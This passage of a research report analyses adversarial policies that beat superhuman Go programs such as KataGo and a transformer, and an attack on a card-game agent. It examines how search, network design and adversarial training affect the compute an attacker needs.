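All the slopes are for a fixed adversary, but a real attacker could respond to a longer-searching victim by training against it. At 4,096 visits, most of the adversaries in the table faced more search than they had in training. Tseng and colleagues trained a9, the atari-adversary, the stall-adversary and the December 2023 adversary against victims with at most 512 visits, and the May 2024 adversary against victims with at most 1,024. The original cyclic adversary trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, which may be part of the reason it still won 97.3% at 4,096.

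The slopes therefore probably overstate how well search protects against an attacker who knows how much search to expect and has the compute to train at that level. But the attacker does need substantially more compute. The atari-adversary won more than 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues found that quadrupling the victim's visits to 1,024 required slightly more than four times the compute, mostly because each training game used more of it.

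If that held generally, the compute needed for the attack would rise about in proportion to the victim's search. If the defender quadrupled its search, the attacker would need four times as much compute once, to train the adversary, whereas the defender would need four times as much for every move of every game. The extra search could add little compute overall for a victim that plays rarely. For one that plays millions of games, the total compute spent on search could easily exceed what the attacker used for training.

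More training doesn't reliably produce an attack that works at high visits. The atari-adversary had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the stall-adversary's training also levelled off. Tseng and colleagues decline to predict what further training would have done. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so a plateau doesn't prove that a run has failed. Training against high visits isn't always necessary either, since a9 can beat v9 at 65,536 visits after training only against opponents using 512.

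### An attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues tested a system other than KataGo, applying their approximate best response method to a proprietary replica of AlphaZero. The attacker's search and curriculum were similar to those in the KataGo attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

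That works out to a loss of about 28 Elo per doubling of visits, counting no search as one visit, which is close to a9's slope against v9. The figures are comparable only if the same opponent earned both win rates. An opponent retrained against the searching victim would do better at 800 visits, making the slope flatter than it is for a fixed attack.

It is uncertain whether the replica was superhuman, because it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate its strength at 800 visits indirectly, through chains of other programs. One chain puts it at about 3,174 Elo, among the top 300 human players, and another puts it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The result still indicates that a slow decline with search isn't unique to KataGo. But KataGo and the replica both learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so the result isn't evidence about other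 kinds of agents.

### A card game with hidden cards

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested search as a defense in a very different game, Legends of Code and Magic. It is a two-player card game designed for AI competitions, and neither player can see the other's hand or the order of the other's deck. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without search. In 2024 Haluška and Schmid trained an opponent that beat ByteRL about 90% of the time.

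Rubin built an agent that does search. A player in this game completes a whole turn before the opponent moves, so the agent compares plans for entire turns, as follows:

1. It builds up plans one action at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The number it keeps is the *beam width*.
2. It samples $W$ *worlds*, which are guesses about the opponent's hidden hand and deck that fit what has happened so far.
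3. In each sampled world, it plays out one reply turn by the opponent and has a value network score the result.
4. It averages each plan's scores across the worlds and carries out the plan with the highest average.

The method is theoretically unsound because it treats the hidden cards as known within each sampled world, whereas a real player has to choose without knowing which world they are in. One might therefore expect this kind of search to make an agent stronger in ordinary games but easier to exploit.

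To test this, Rubin repeated the attack on ByteRL and ran the same attack against two versions of the searching agent. Each attacker started from an existing policy and trained against its frozen victim for 250 rounds of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The win rates below are averages over the last five evaluations, with the peak win rate included for comparison.

| Victim | Attacker's win rate | Peak |
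|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search agent, 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search agent, 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both searching agents lost far fewer games than ByteRL did. Unlike the attackers used to measure the Go slopes, these attackers trained against the search they would face, so they had a chance to adapt to it.

These results don't isolate the effect of search. ByteRL's recurrent network takes in the history of the game, while Rubin's agents use networks that see only the current state and learned by imitating other players. The natural control would be to attack Rubin's own network with its search switched off. In the attack tests, the searching agents also knew which cards were in the attacker's deck. In other games against ByteRL, that knowledge raised the agent's win rate to 59.6%, from 50.5% when it assumed that every available card was equally likely.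 Search could explain most of the 21-to-28-point improvement, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it contributed.

The comparison between 16 and 64 worlds is even less informative. The number of worlds is how many guesses about the hidden cards the agent averages over, while the beam width sets the search width separately. Taken at face value, quadrupling the number of worlds made the agent easier to exploit by 7.4 points.

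Rubin ran only one attack on each victim, and the result of a second run with a different random seed might differ by several points. Even within single runs, the peak was 3 to 7 points above the final average. The gap between 16 and 64 worlds is therefore too small to show which setting is safer.

More search could actually make the agent easier to exploit. With fewer samples, its choices are noisier, and noisy play may be harder to exploit in a game of hidden information. Rubin's competition agent, which averages over up to 384 worlds, hasn't been tested against the attack, but Rubin expects it to be more exploitable than the versions that were.

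## Why does search stop some exploits and not others?

Sixteen visits per move stop most pass attacks, and a few thousand stop the gift attack, but the cyclic adversary still won most of its games against an agent using ten million visits per move. Search corrects a mistake only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. The number of visits needed depends on how many moves separate the mistake from its visible consequence and how much probability the policy head assigns to those moves.

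### How the network steers the search

KataGo's selection rule, a version of the PUCT formula, adds an exploration bonus to each move's average evaluation $V$. The bonus is larger for moves with a high policy probability $P$ and shrinks as more walks go through the move. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus instead and follows the move with the lowest result.

Suppose the search favours move A, but only move B saves the game. After many walks through A, its bonus is close to zero. B therefore gets its $k$-th walk once its own bonus exceeds the gap between the two averages, which happens roughly when

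$$n > \left(\frac{k\,[V(A)-V(B)]}{1.1\,P(B)}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier walks through the position. Take an invented gap of 0.2 between the two values. If the policy head gives B a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 330 walks. If the probability is 0.1%, that takes about 33,000. A wrong value estimate adds to the delay. If B keeps looking bad until ten walks have gone through it, the tenth comes after about 33,000 walks in the first case and 3.3 million in the second.

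The cyclic attack causes a different problem. While the ring is on the board, the network rates almost every position as a near-certain win for the victim, so A and B look equally good, and the adversary's replies all look equally harmless. When the values are equal, PUCT divides the walks in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If $d$ moves lead to the capture and each has probability $p$, a share $p^d$ of the walks gets there. Reaching the capture once then takes about

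$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^d = b^d \text{ visits, where } b = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $p=0.1$, a capture three moves away takes 1,000 visits and a capture eight moves away takes 100 million. Each extra move of delay multiplies the number of visits the defender needs by $b$, here 10. This is a simplification, since the probabilities differ from move to move. An obvious reply with a probability near 1 barely increases the number of visits.

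Reaching the capture once isn't enough, because $V(A)$ averages the values of all positions searched beneath A. One certain loss among 1,000 positions lowers an average of 99% only to 98.9%. The search then returns to the losing line more often, because on the adversary's turns it favours moves that are bad for the victim, but it needs further visits to lower the average.

### Short traps

The pass attack is a trap only two moves long. The victim passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. The search scores a finished game by its actual result instead of the network's estimate, so it only has to look two moves ahead to detect the trap.

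The gift attack takes slightly longer. It relies on the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. As Tseng and colleagues describe it, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but superko makes that move illegal. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life, which badly damages KataGo's position.

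The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. A human could decline to offer the stones, for instance by connecting them to the rest of the group.

The trap seems to be about three moves long (the gift, the capture and the forbidden recapture), though this is inferred from the description, not measured. The search applies the rules exactly, so once it gets past the capture, it excludes the illegal recapture. That would explain why the attack works at 512 visits and fades soon after 1,024.

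Some cyclic attacks are short too. The atari-adversary is named after *atari*, the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while it surrounds a ring of the victim's stones that contains *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. It is normally a reliable connection because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim could save the ring by capturing any of several stones in atari, but it protects the joint instead. This fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

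The atari-adversary's steep decline between 512 and 4,096 victim visits therefore fits the explanation, even though its attack is cyclic. The delay formula also applies to the opponent's moves, which can explain why a 512-visit search so often misses a capture one move after the mistake. With a gap of 0.2, a search that sends 500 walks through a position never tries a move whose probability is below about 0.8%.

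The stall-adversary's weakness against search is harder to explain. It passes for its first few moves, then forms a ring, and it weakens as quickly as the atari-adversary when the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues had expected it to hold up better because they started its training from the original cyclic adversary, which beats victims that use a lot of search.

They suggest that the adversaries that generalise to high visits may have had more training compute, or that the starting point and curriculum determine which attack a training run settles on. They don't mention the length of the trap, but their ideas are compatible with the depth explanation because they concern why training finds one kind of trap and not another. Neither idea explains every case. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network and the stall-adversary both started from strong cyclic adversaries and used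 coarse curricula, yet only the first generalises.

### Long traps

In the original cyclic attack, the network's error lasts as long as the ring is on the board. Wang and colleagues showed this with pairs of almost identical boards, including one from a real game in which they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change did not affect the best next moves, the liberties or the survival of any group, and it shifted the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. If the ring is still there after the few moves a search looks ahead, the search is therefore likely to repeat the same error.

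The estimate can also flip back and forth when the capture is near the limit of the search. In an example on the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, where the victim used 4,096 visits, the victim's estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It swung between the extremes three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. This happened during a *ko fight*, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and have to play elsewhere before taking it back. Those extra moves may have repeatedly pushed the capture beyond the depth of the search.

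The cyclic adversary's training history also supports this. A Go expert on the team looked at five games against each of four victims at regular intervals during the run. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by surrounding large groups, mostly not rings, that had few liberties. The victim could usually save its stones until the moment of capture, and the adversary won almost no games against victims using 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but its traps were still short and it struggled against search. It didn't start setting longer traps and winning consistently against stronger search until near 500 million steps.

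That early style also helps explain the atari-adversary. Tseng and colleagues started training it from a version saved at 227 million steps, and its attack still resembles the one the expert saw at that stage.

### Giving the victim more visits at the critical moment

More search could lower the attacker's win rate without helping the victim recognize the trap. It makes the victim harder to predict and less like the opponents the attacker trained against, and it might lead the victim to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore took positions from games the victim had lost and tested whether more visits would change its move.

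The researchers started with ten games in which an older version of the cyclic adversary, trained against victims using at most 256 visits, had beaten a victim using 1,600. In each game, a Go expert picked the last position from which the victim could still win, favouring positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. The researchers then reran the search with more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

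They ran the same test on six other positions in which the adversary could capture the ring three moves after the decisive mistake.

| Visits | Repaired, of ten positions | Repaired, of six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (original game) | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The last three-move trap still worked against the search at one million visits but not at 2.5 million. In one position from the set of ten, the move was correct at 50,000 visits, inconclusive at 100,000, and correct again at 250,000, so extra search doesn't always help steadily.

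The samples are very small. Eight repairs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97% (calculated). That range assumes a random sample, but the expert chose the positions by hand.

Even so, the three-move traps show that the number of moves isn't all that matters. Two of them needed between 5,000 and 50,000 visits, and one needed more than a million. If the number of visits needed were exactly $b^3$, $b$ would be between 17 and 37 for the two easiest and between 100 and 136 for the hardest. The three-move traps were also no easier to repair than the other ten positions, which the expert hadn't selected for short delays. The search has to get through a series of moves to which the network assigns low probability, and even a short series can be very improbable.

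The delay between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture seems to be longer when the victim searches more. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against a victim using 1,600 visits and 25 of the final adversary's wins against one using ten million. The average delay was 6.36 moves in the first sample and 8.36 in the second ($p=0.014$). The first sample included six three-move traps, and the second had none shorter than five moves.

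Some of that difference could come from looking only at games the adversary won. A victim with ten million visits escapes the shallowest traps, so those games drop out of the sample. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be large, because the adversary won about 77% of its games. But the six three-move traps in the first sample make up about the same share as the games the adversary lost, and removing them would raise that sample's average to 7.42 (arithmetic). In the extreme case where the victim escaped exactly the shortest traps, looking only at wins could account for about half of the increase.

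The final adversary's traps were much harder to fix with more search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from random games in which this adversary had beaten a victim using one million visits, and reran the victim's search with one billion. The victim still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed they quote for high-end consumer hardware, a billion visits works out to more than four days per move.

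The five positions show that some of these mistakes persist even with a thousand times more search. They are too few to show that a billion visits almost never help. The result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 48% (calculated), and it applies only to positions where a million visits had already failed.

### How much search the attacker needs

The adversaries usually play with 600 visits, more than the 512 that some victims use, so they might win by searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' search while keeping the victim at 512 visits. The gift-, atari- and stall-adversaries won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search. With 64 visits, an eighth of the victim's number, they won between 55% and 91%, and the stall-adversary did as well as it had with 600.

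Beyond a certain point, more search doesn't help the attacker much. Against a victim using 4,096 visits, the original cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more didn't help and may have hurt. The pass-adversary also gained nothing from extra visits against a victim using eight visits.

A likely reason is that the adversary's network has already learned the attack. Its policy head gives high probabilities to the moves that build the trap, so a small search can work out the details. The defender needs far more visits because its search has to overcome its own network's probabilities.

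### Predicting the victim's replies

The attacker can gain more from predicting the victim accurately than from searching deeper. Wang and colleagues describe four versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how the adversary's search chooses the victim's moves.

- *A-MCTS-S* is the basic version, which treats the victim as if it didn't search. Each predicted move takes one network evaluation.
- *A-MCTS-S++* averages the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does when it chooses a move. There are eight such copies, so simulating the victim can take up to eight times as much compute.
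- *A-MCTS-R* runs a new search for the victim each time the victim is to move. With the victim's full number of visits, it models the victim exactly, apart from random variation in the search, but it multiplies the adversary's compute by that number.
- *A-MCTS-VM* uses a second network trained to predict the victim's moves. Wang and colleagues propose this version for future work.

A-MCTS-R raised the pass-adversary's win rate from 15% to 88% against a victim using eight visits. It also took the adversary about eight times as much compute, and the attack still mostly failed when the victim used 16 visits. Accurately predicting the victim's moves lets the attacker exploit only the mistakes that the victim still makes after searching.

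The cyclic adversary also lost some games partly because it predicted the victim's moves poorly. The Go expert studied ten of its losses to a victim with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the victim had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing, so it didn't win by avoiding rings. In four of the games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the victim save it. This was partly because A-MCTS-S++ predicted the moves of a victim that doesn't search, so it didn't predict a defense that would make the capture urgent. In the other six, the victim broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that would also make sense as a routine way to finish a won game.

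The adversary's win rate falls partly because its model of the victim is inaccurate, and it can improve that model without retraining. An older cyclic adversary won less often as the victim searched more, but it won all its test games after switching to A-MCTS-R. The final version gained nothing from the switch against victims with up to 128 visits because it was already doing so well with A-MCTS-S.

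Modelling the victim exactly is impractical when the victim searches a lot. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with one million would need about 600 million extra visits per move (600 × 1 million). Using only 100 visits each time it simulates the victim would add about 60,000, or 6% of what the victim uses.

That low-compute approximation may be enough to help. In 50 games against a victim with one million visits, the cyclic adversary lost nine, including five in which it had held a winning position. Wang and colleagues tried A-MCTS-R from the last winning position in each of those five games. Simulating 10 victim visits led to the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, 10,000 in four and 100,000 in all five. If the adversary had gone on to win the three games that 100 visits repaired, its wins would have risen from 41 of 50 (82%) to 44 of 50 (88%). They also tested a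 weaker version of the adversary in full games against 8,192 victim visits, with 48 games per setting. Its win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, though not at every step.

A-MCTS-VM could further reduce the compute needed for good predictions. The attacker would fine-tune a copy of the victim's network on the moves the victim chooses after searching, and each prediction would then take only one network evaluation, as in A-MCTS-S. Copying the network requires access to its weights, which gray-box attackers don't have. They could train a predictor from random weights instead, but Wang and colleagues expect this to take more than the tens of millions of steps needed for similar imitation in simpler settings.

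## Do larger or different networks make exploits costlier?

Extra search works poorly against long traps because it relies on a network that evaluates them incorrectly. A better network could correct those evaluations. Larger networks play ordinary games better, but nobody has shown that they are harder to exploit.

### What a larger network adds in ordinary play

The clearest measurements of ordinary strength come from Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

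For each amount of training compute, Jones looked at the best agent it could buy. Between random play and perfect play, that agent's rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. The same result can be written in terms of odds. Give each player a strength $\gamma$ such that A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. A lead of 400 Elo then means ten times the strength, so if $C$ is the training compute,

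$$\gamma \propto C^{500/400} = C^{1.25}.$$

Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by $2^{1.25}\approx 2.4$, which gives a win rate of about 70% (arithmetic). Jones rounds this to two-thirds.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found power laws of this kind in Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that they hold for network size as well as compute. If the same law applied to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have got stronger programs for the same training time by using networks up to 100 times larger than AlphaZero's. Neumann and Gros don't claim that it does, because those games are far larger than the ones they tested. They also point out that smaller networks run faster, which matters when playing time is limited.

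Jones also found that an agent with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it wasn't searching at all. If ten times the training is worth 500 Elo, so is fifteen times the search, which works out to about 128 Elo per doubling of search. That is in line with the rough estimate of 110 to 150 for KataGo in ordinary play.

These results all concern average strength against other agents from the same family. Two agents that are equally strong by Jones's exchange rate could differ greatly in exploitability, because the adversary a9 loses only 30 Elo when the victim doubles its search.

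In the limit, scale would eliminate exploits, because nobody can exploit a perfect player. Jones's best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. This doesn't prove that the agents were perfect, because a perfect player in a lost position has no reason to prefer moves that would confuse its opponent. The compute required for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size, and on a 9×9 board it took just under three hours on one gaming graphics card. A 19×19 board is ten steps larger. At the same growth rate, it would require $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, times as much compute, which would take over 90,000 years on the same card. This extrapolation goes far beyond the boards Jones tested, but it suggests that a program can be superhuman on a 19×19 board and still be far from perfect.

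### How victim size enters the attacker's bill

The adversaries in the Go studies are tiny. Tseng and colleagues list how many parameters (values adjusted during training) most of the networks have.

| Network | Design | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All the adversaries | Convolutional, 6 blocks | 1.0 million |
| Control network | Convolutional, 10 blocks | 3.0 million |
| Small transformer | 4 layers | 8.0 million |
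| Medium transformer | 8 layers | 15.1 million |
| Transformer victim | 16 layers | 29.2 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 and May 2024 | Convolutional, 18 blocks | 26.4 million |
| KataGo, 2022, and v9 | Convolutional, 40 blocks | 46.6 million |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to its compute use. KataGo's 18-block network has just over half as many parameters as the 40-block one, but it uses about as much compute per visit and plays better.

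A larger victim raises the attacker's compute even if it's no harder to fool. Suppose the attack takes $G$ turns of training play, the victim uses $n$ visits per move, and one evaluation by the victim's network costs $c$. About 300 of the adversary's 600 visits also run the victim's network. Ignoring the adversary's own small network, the attack costs roughly

$$G \times c \times (n + 300).$$

Doubling $c$ doubles both the compute needed for the attack and the compute the defender uses per move. A larger network adds protection beyond this only if it raises $G$, the amount of practice the adversary needs.

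### Replacing the convolutional network

The type of network might matter. KataGo's networks are *convolutional*, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through several layers. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also use convolutional networks and have the same weakness. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups.

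A *vision transformer* has no such restriction. It cuts the board into patches, and each layer can relate any patch to any other. Tseng and colleagues built one by replacing everything between KataGo's inputs and its output layers, and they kept most of its self-play recipe. A 19×19 board, padded to 20×20, becomes 100 patches of 2×2 points.

The networks were trained in order of size to save compute. The 4-layer network played itself for 64 GPU-days. The 8-layer network first trained on the 4-layer network's games, then generated its own, for about 300 GPU-days. The 16-layer network was trained the same way and became the victim. Training all three took 563 GPU-days.

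At 32,768 visits, the finished transformer's estimated rating is just below the highest any human had reached. Playing publicly on the KGS server with 65,536 visits, it climbed to ninth place. It won two of three games against professionals, losing the other after Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, opened with the "Flying Dagger", a difficult corner sequence. Early KataGo networks had trouble with the same sequence until the developers added positions from it to the training games. The transformer had trained without those positions.

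The original cyclic adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, raising the victim's search from 1 visit to 2,048. The resulting adversary won 78% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training. The Go expert on the team beat the transformer by hand at the same number of visits and found this attack the easiest of those he copied.

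The new adversary fills the board densely and leaves small groups inside the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the study, says the strategy is still a cyclic-group attack. He doubts that the particular variant an adversary happens to find means very much.

Both compute figures are estimates of what the runs would have needed at a lower numerical precision. Tseng and colleagues mistakenly ran the transformer at an unnecessarily high precision, which slowed the runs. The actual figures were 1,247 GPU-days for the victim and 711 for the adversary. The attacker's added compute was therefore 57% of the victim's in practice, or 73% after the correction (percentages calculated from the reported figures).

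Both percentages are far higher than KataGo's, mainly because the transformer took so little compute to train. KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks took 60 to 74 times as much training compute as the transformer, and adapting existing adversaries to them took 1,098 and 293 GPU-days. The transformer attack took 409 GPU-days, which is between the two. The comparison is loose because the attacks began from different adversaries and ended at different win rates, and KataGo had also trained on cyclic positions. Still, it provides no evidence that the attacker's compute grows in proportion to the victim's.

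### Vulnerability during training

Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar settings as a control. After 121 GPU-days, it was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer and had a fifth as many parameters. The convolutional design was therefore more efficient for ordinary Go.

The control network also lost heavily to the adversary trained against the transformer, although that adversary had never played against it before. The weakness the adversary learned to exploit is therefore not specific to transformers.

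In saved versions of both victims, vulnerability to the original adversary and to the transformer's adversary appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away. Versions that were better at ordinary Go were generally more vulnerable. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength, but the evidence is weak because there was only one training run of each kind.

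The moves to larger transformers are the closest thing to a test of size. The 16-layer network first trained for 22 GPU-days on games that the smaller networks had played, which made it 286 Elo stronger than the 8-layer network at 256 visits. Its vulnerability started low, because its weights were random, but rose quickly during this training. The larger network therefore gained both ordinary strength and the smaller networks' vulnerability from their games.

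However, neither adversary changed during these tests, so they are limited evidence of how much compute an exploit takes. The original adversary learned to trap a strong KataGo network. A beginner network may escape only because it doesn't respond as a strong player would, and it becomes easier to trap as it learns to play like the adversary's usual target. An adversary trained against the beginner might beat it sooner and with less compute.

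### Was the transformer too shallow?

Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board. If sixteen layers are too few to reason about a ring that spans the board, the transformer should cope better on smaller boards. The original attack on KataGo also won on boards of 12×12 and larger.

In a cyclic position built by hand on an 11×11 board, Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average over ten trials. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered White's chance to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer correctly favored Black even with the ring intact, giving White a 6.5% chance.

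The researchers conclude that adding a few layers wouldn't help much, though a much deeper transformer might. The 16-layer network was probably weaker than a network of its size could be, because another network of the same design, which they trained on games by KataGo's stronger networks, was an estimated 277 Elo stronger at 300 visits.

Small boards are a limited test bed because a program that plays almost perfectly leaves little to exploit, and KataGo's lead developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved. The adversaries won some games on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but by playing ordinary Go with a scoring bonus that favoured Black. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least 13×13 for anyone who can't experiment at full size.

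### Other Go programs

Switching to a different program offers some protection against an adversary trained against another one. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original adversary won only 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 victim visits and 6.1% against Leela Zero at up to 40,000. The page shows two of the wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A 19×19 board has 361 points, so the adversary evidently controlled the whole board in both games, and White's bonus accounts for the difference.

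These low win rates are poor evidence that a new attack would take a lot of compute. The win rate against the transformer was even lower, at 2.5%, before the adversary trained against it. Neither Go team reports the compute needed to adapt the adversary to Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

Attacks can also transfer well between different designs. Wang and colleagues trained their 2023 adversary against a 60-block KataGo network, and it was effective against the newer 18-block design too. The gift-adversary didn't win a single game against the 2022 KataGo network or the transformer, even when those networks used only four visits. They may lack the flaw, or the adversary may be bad at steering them into the positions it exploits. KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, which supports the second explanation.

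### A hybrid network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a network that mixes the two designs, called ResTNet. It alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board.

The arrangement of convolutional and transformer blocks strongly affects how often a network wins. On 9×9 boards, several six-block networks trained by self-play were tested against four KataGo networks. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of games and the purely transformer network won 39.9%. Networks with four convolutional and two transformer blocks won between 43.9% and 60.8%, depending on the order of the blocks, with the same number of parameters. The best arrangement took about 49% longer per evaluation than the convolutional network (a calculated figure),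 but it won more games even with equal thinking time.

For 19×19 boards, they trained a ten-block hybrid network and a ten-block convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. To test both networks against the cyclic attack, they started play from positions in 24 games from Wang and colleagues' collection where a ring was already on the board. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each position.

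| | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Mean squared error in judging the rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The errors are on a scale where +1 means Black owns a point and −1 means White does, so a confident wrong prediction has an error of 4 and a prediction of 0 has an error of 1. An average of 1.07 is slightly worse than predicting 0 every time. It would also be consistent with a network that is confidently wrong about 27% of the time and otherwise right. The same interpretation gives 65% for the convolutional network. These percentages are close to the shares of games each network lost.

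Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points on the loss rates, which would be reasonable if the 720 games were independent. But the games share 24 starting positions, and if the position largely decides the result, the true margins could be closer to 17 or 18 points (calculated). The difference between the networks is large enough to remain clear even with those wider margins.

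It is still unknown whether the hybrid takes more compute to exploit, because the adversary was trained against KataGo and was not adapted to the hybrid. The transformer passed the same sort of test and then lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary. Ju and colleagues suggest testing the hybrid against other adversarial strategies. Their tests also used small networks, and the KataGo opponents on the 19×19 board were early ten-block versions, far weaker than the networks the Go attacks target.

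Their convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost 70% of the time from these positions, so self-play can't be the whole explanation for the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues had named self-play as a likely remaining candidate after ruling out convolution. Large rings are also rare in human games, and a network that seldom sees them may misjudge them however it is trained.

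### The missing experiment

No published experiment varies network size alone and measures the compute needed for a new attack. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against only the largest of their three transformers, and size and training time grew together in that run. KataGo's networks differ in size, but also in block design, training data and exposure to cyclic positions.

A proper test would require training networks of several sizes on the same games and attacking each from the same starting adversary until the adversary reached the same win rate. It would also require several attacks per size, because the attacks on KataGo's two 18-block networks differed almost fourfold, and a difference that large could easily hide the effect of doubling the network's size.

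Existing Go puzzles could provide a partial check that takes less compute. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared different KataGo networks and amounts of search on endgame puzzles for which a solver has computed the best moves. Such puzzles can be used to measure distance from perfect play without an adversary, but only in the positions they include.

KataGo has moved on to larger networks. In May 2024, its developers released the first network in a 28-block series, which they expected to be much stronger than its predecessors, though slower to run. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because they would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their modified code. KataGo added a 40-block network with 768 channels in April 2026, three times as many channels as the 40-block network of 2022, and added support for transformers in July 2026. A web search on 5 December 2026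 found no published attack on the 28-block series or anything later. One search can easily miss work, and if no attacks have been published, that may only mean that few people have tried.

A network that is stronger in matches is not necessarily harder to exploit. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which offers specialised networks for download, a network tuned for head-to-head play might be fragile in unfamiliar situations.

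## What did training on known exploits do to the cost of the next one?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, also tried changing the network's training positions without changing its design. In December 2022, he set a small share of the self-play games in the volunteers' training run to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This method, called *positional adversarial training*, stopped the attacks that supplied the positions, but researchers later found new attacks.

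### How the training works

KataGo was already starting some self-play games from unusual positions, such as the Flying Dagger opening. Tseng and colleagues put the share at 14%. For the cyclic attack, Wu picked positions by hand from games played by Wang and colleagues' adversary. He also spent several hours adding contrasting versions, in which the same group had more or fewer liberties or *eyes*. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and the opponent can't capture a group with two of them. Some eyes look breakable but are safe when the group forms a ring, because the stones around them connect through the rest of the ring. A network trained only on rings that end up captured might learn to treat safe rings as lost too.

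When a game starts close to the capture, the search is more likely to find it, and the network then learns from the corrected play. This helps even if the network still misjudges some positions. Raising the saving move's probability from 0.1% to 1% makes the search try it about a hundred times sooner.

Wang and colleagues gave the same board, with a ring on it, to KataGo's 2022 network and a later one trained on cyclic positions. The two networks differed most clearly in a few channels of layer 26. Changing one stone to break the ring altered those channels in the 2022 network in a similar way. The training therefore seems to have changed how KataGo represents rings in particular, although the error may begin in an earlier layer.

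### How long the first patch took

The original adversary's win rate fell steadily over about six months of training on known exploits. Just before that training began, the adversary won all 50 test games against the newest network at 200 visits. Against the May 2023 network, it won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits.

KataGo was training networks of 18, 40 and 60 blocks on the same games at the time. They became resistant at about the same rate for a given amount of data, so the pace seems to have depended more on the training games than on the network's size or design.

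The pace was probably slow because so few of those games involved rings. Wu wasn't sure the initial 0.08% share would have any effect, and he raised it later as online players found other versions of the attack. Between December 2022 and May 2023, games from cyclic positions took perhaps 2 to 8 of the training run's roughly 2,800 V100 GPU-days (calculated from shares of 0.08% to 0.3%).

### The attacks that followed

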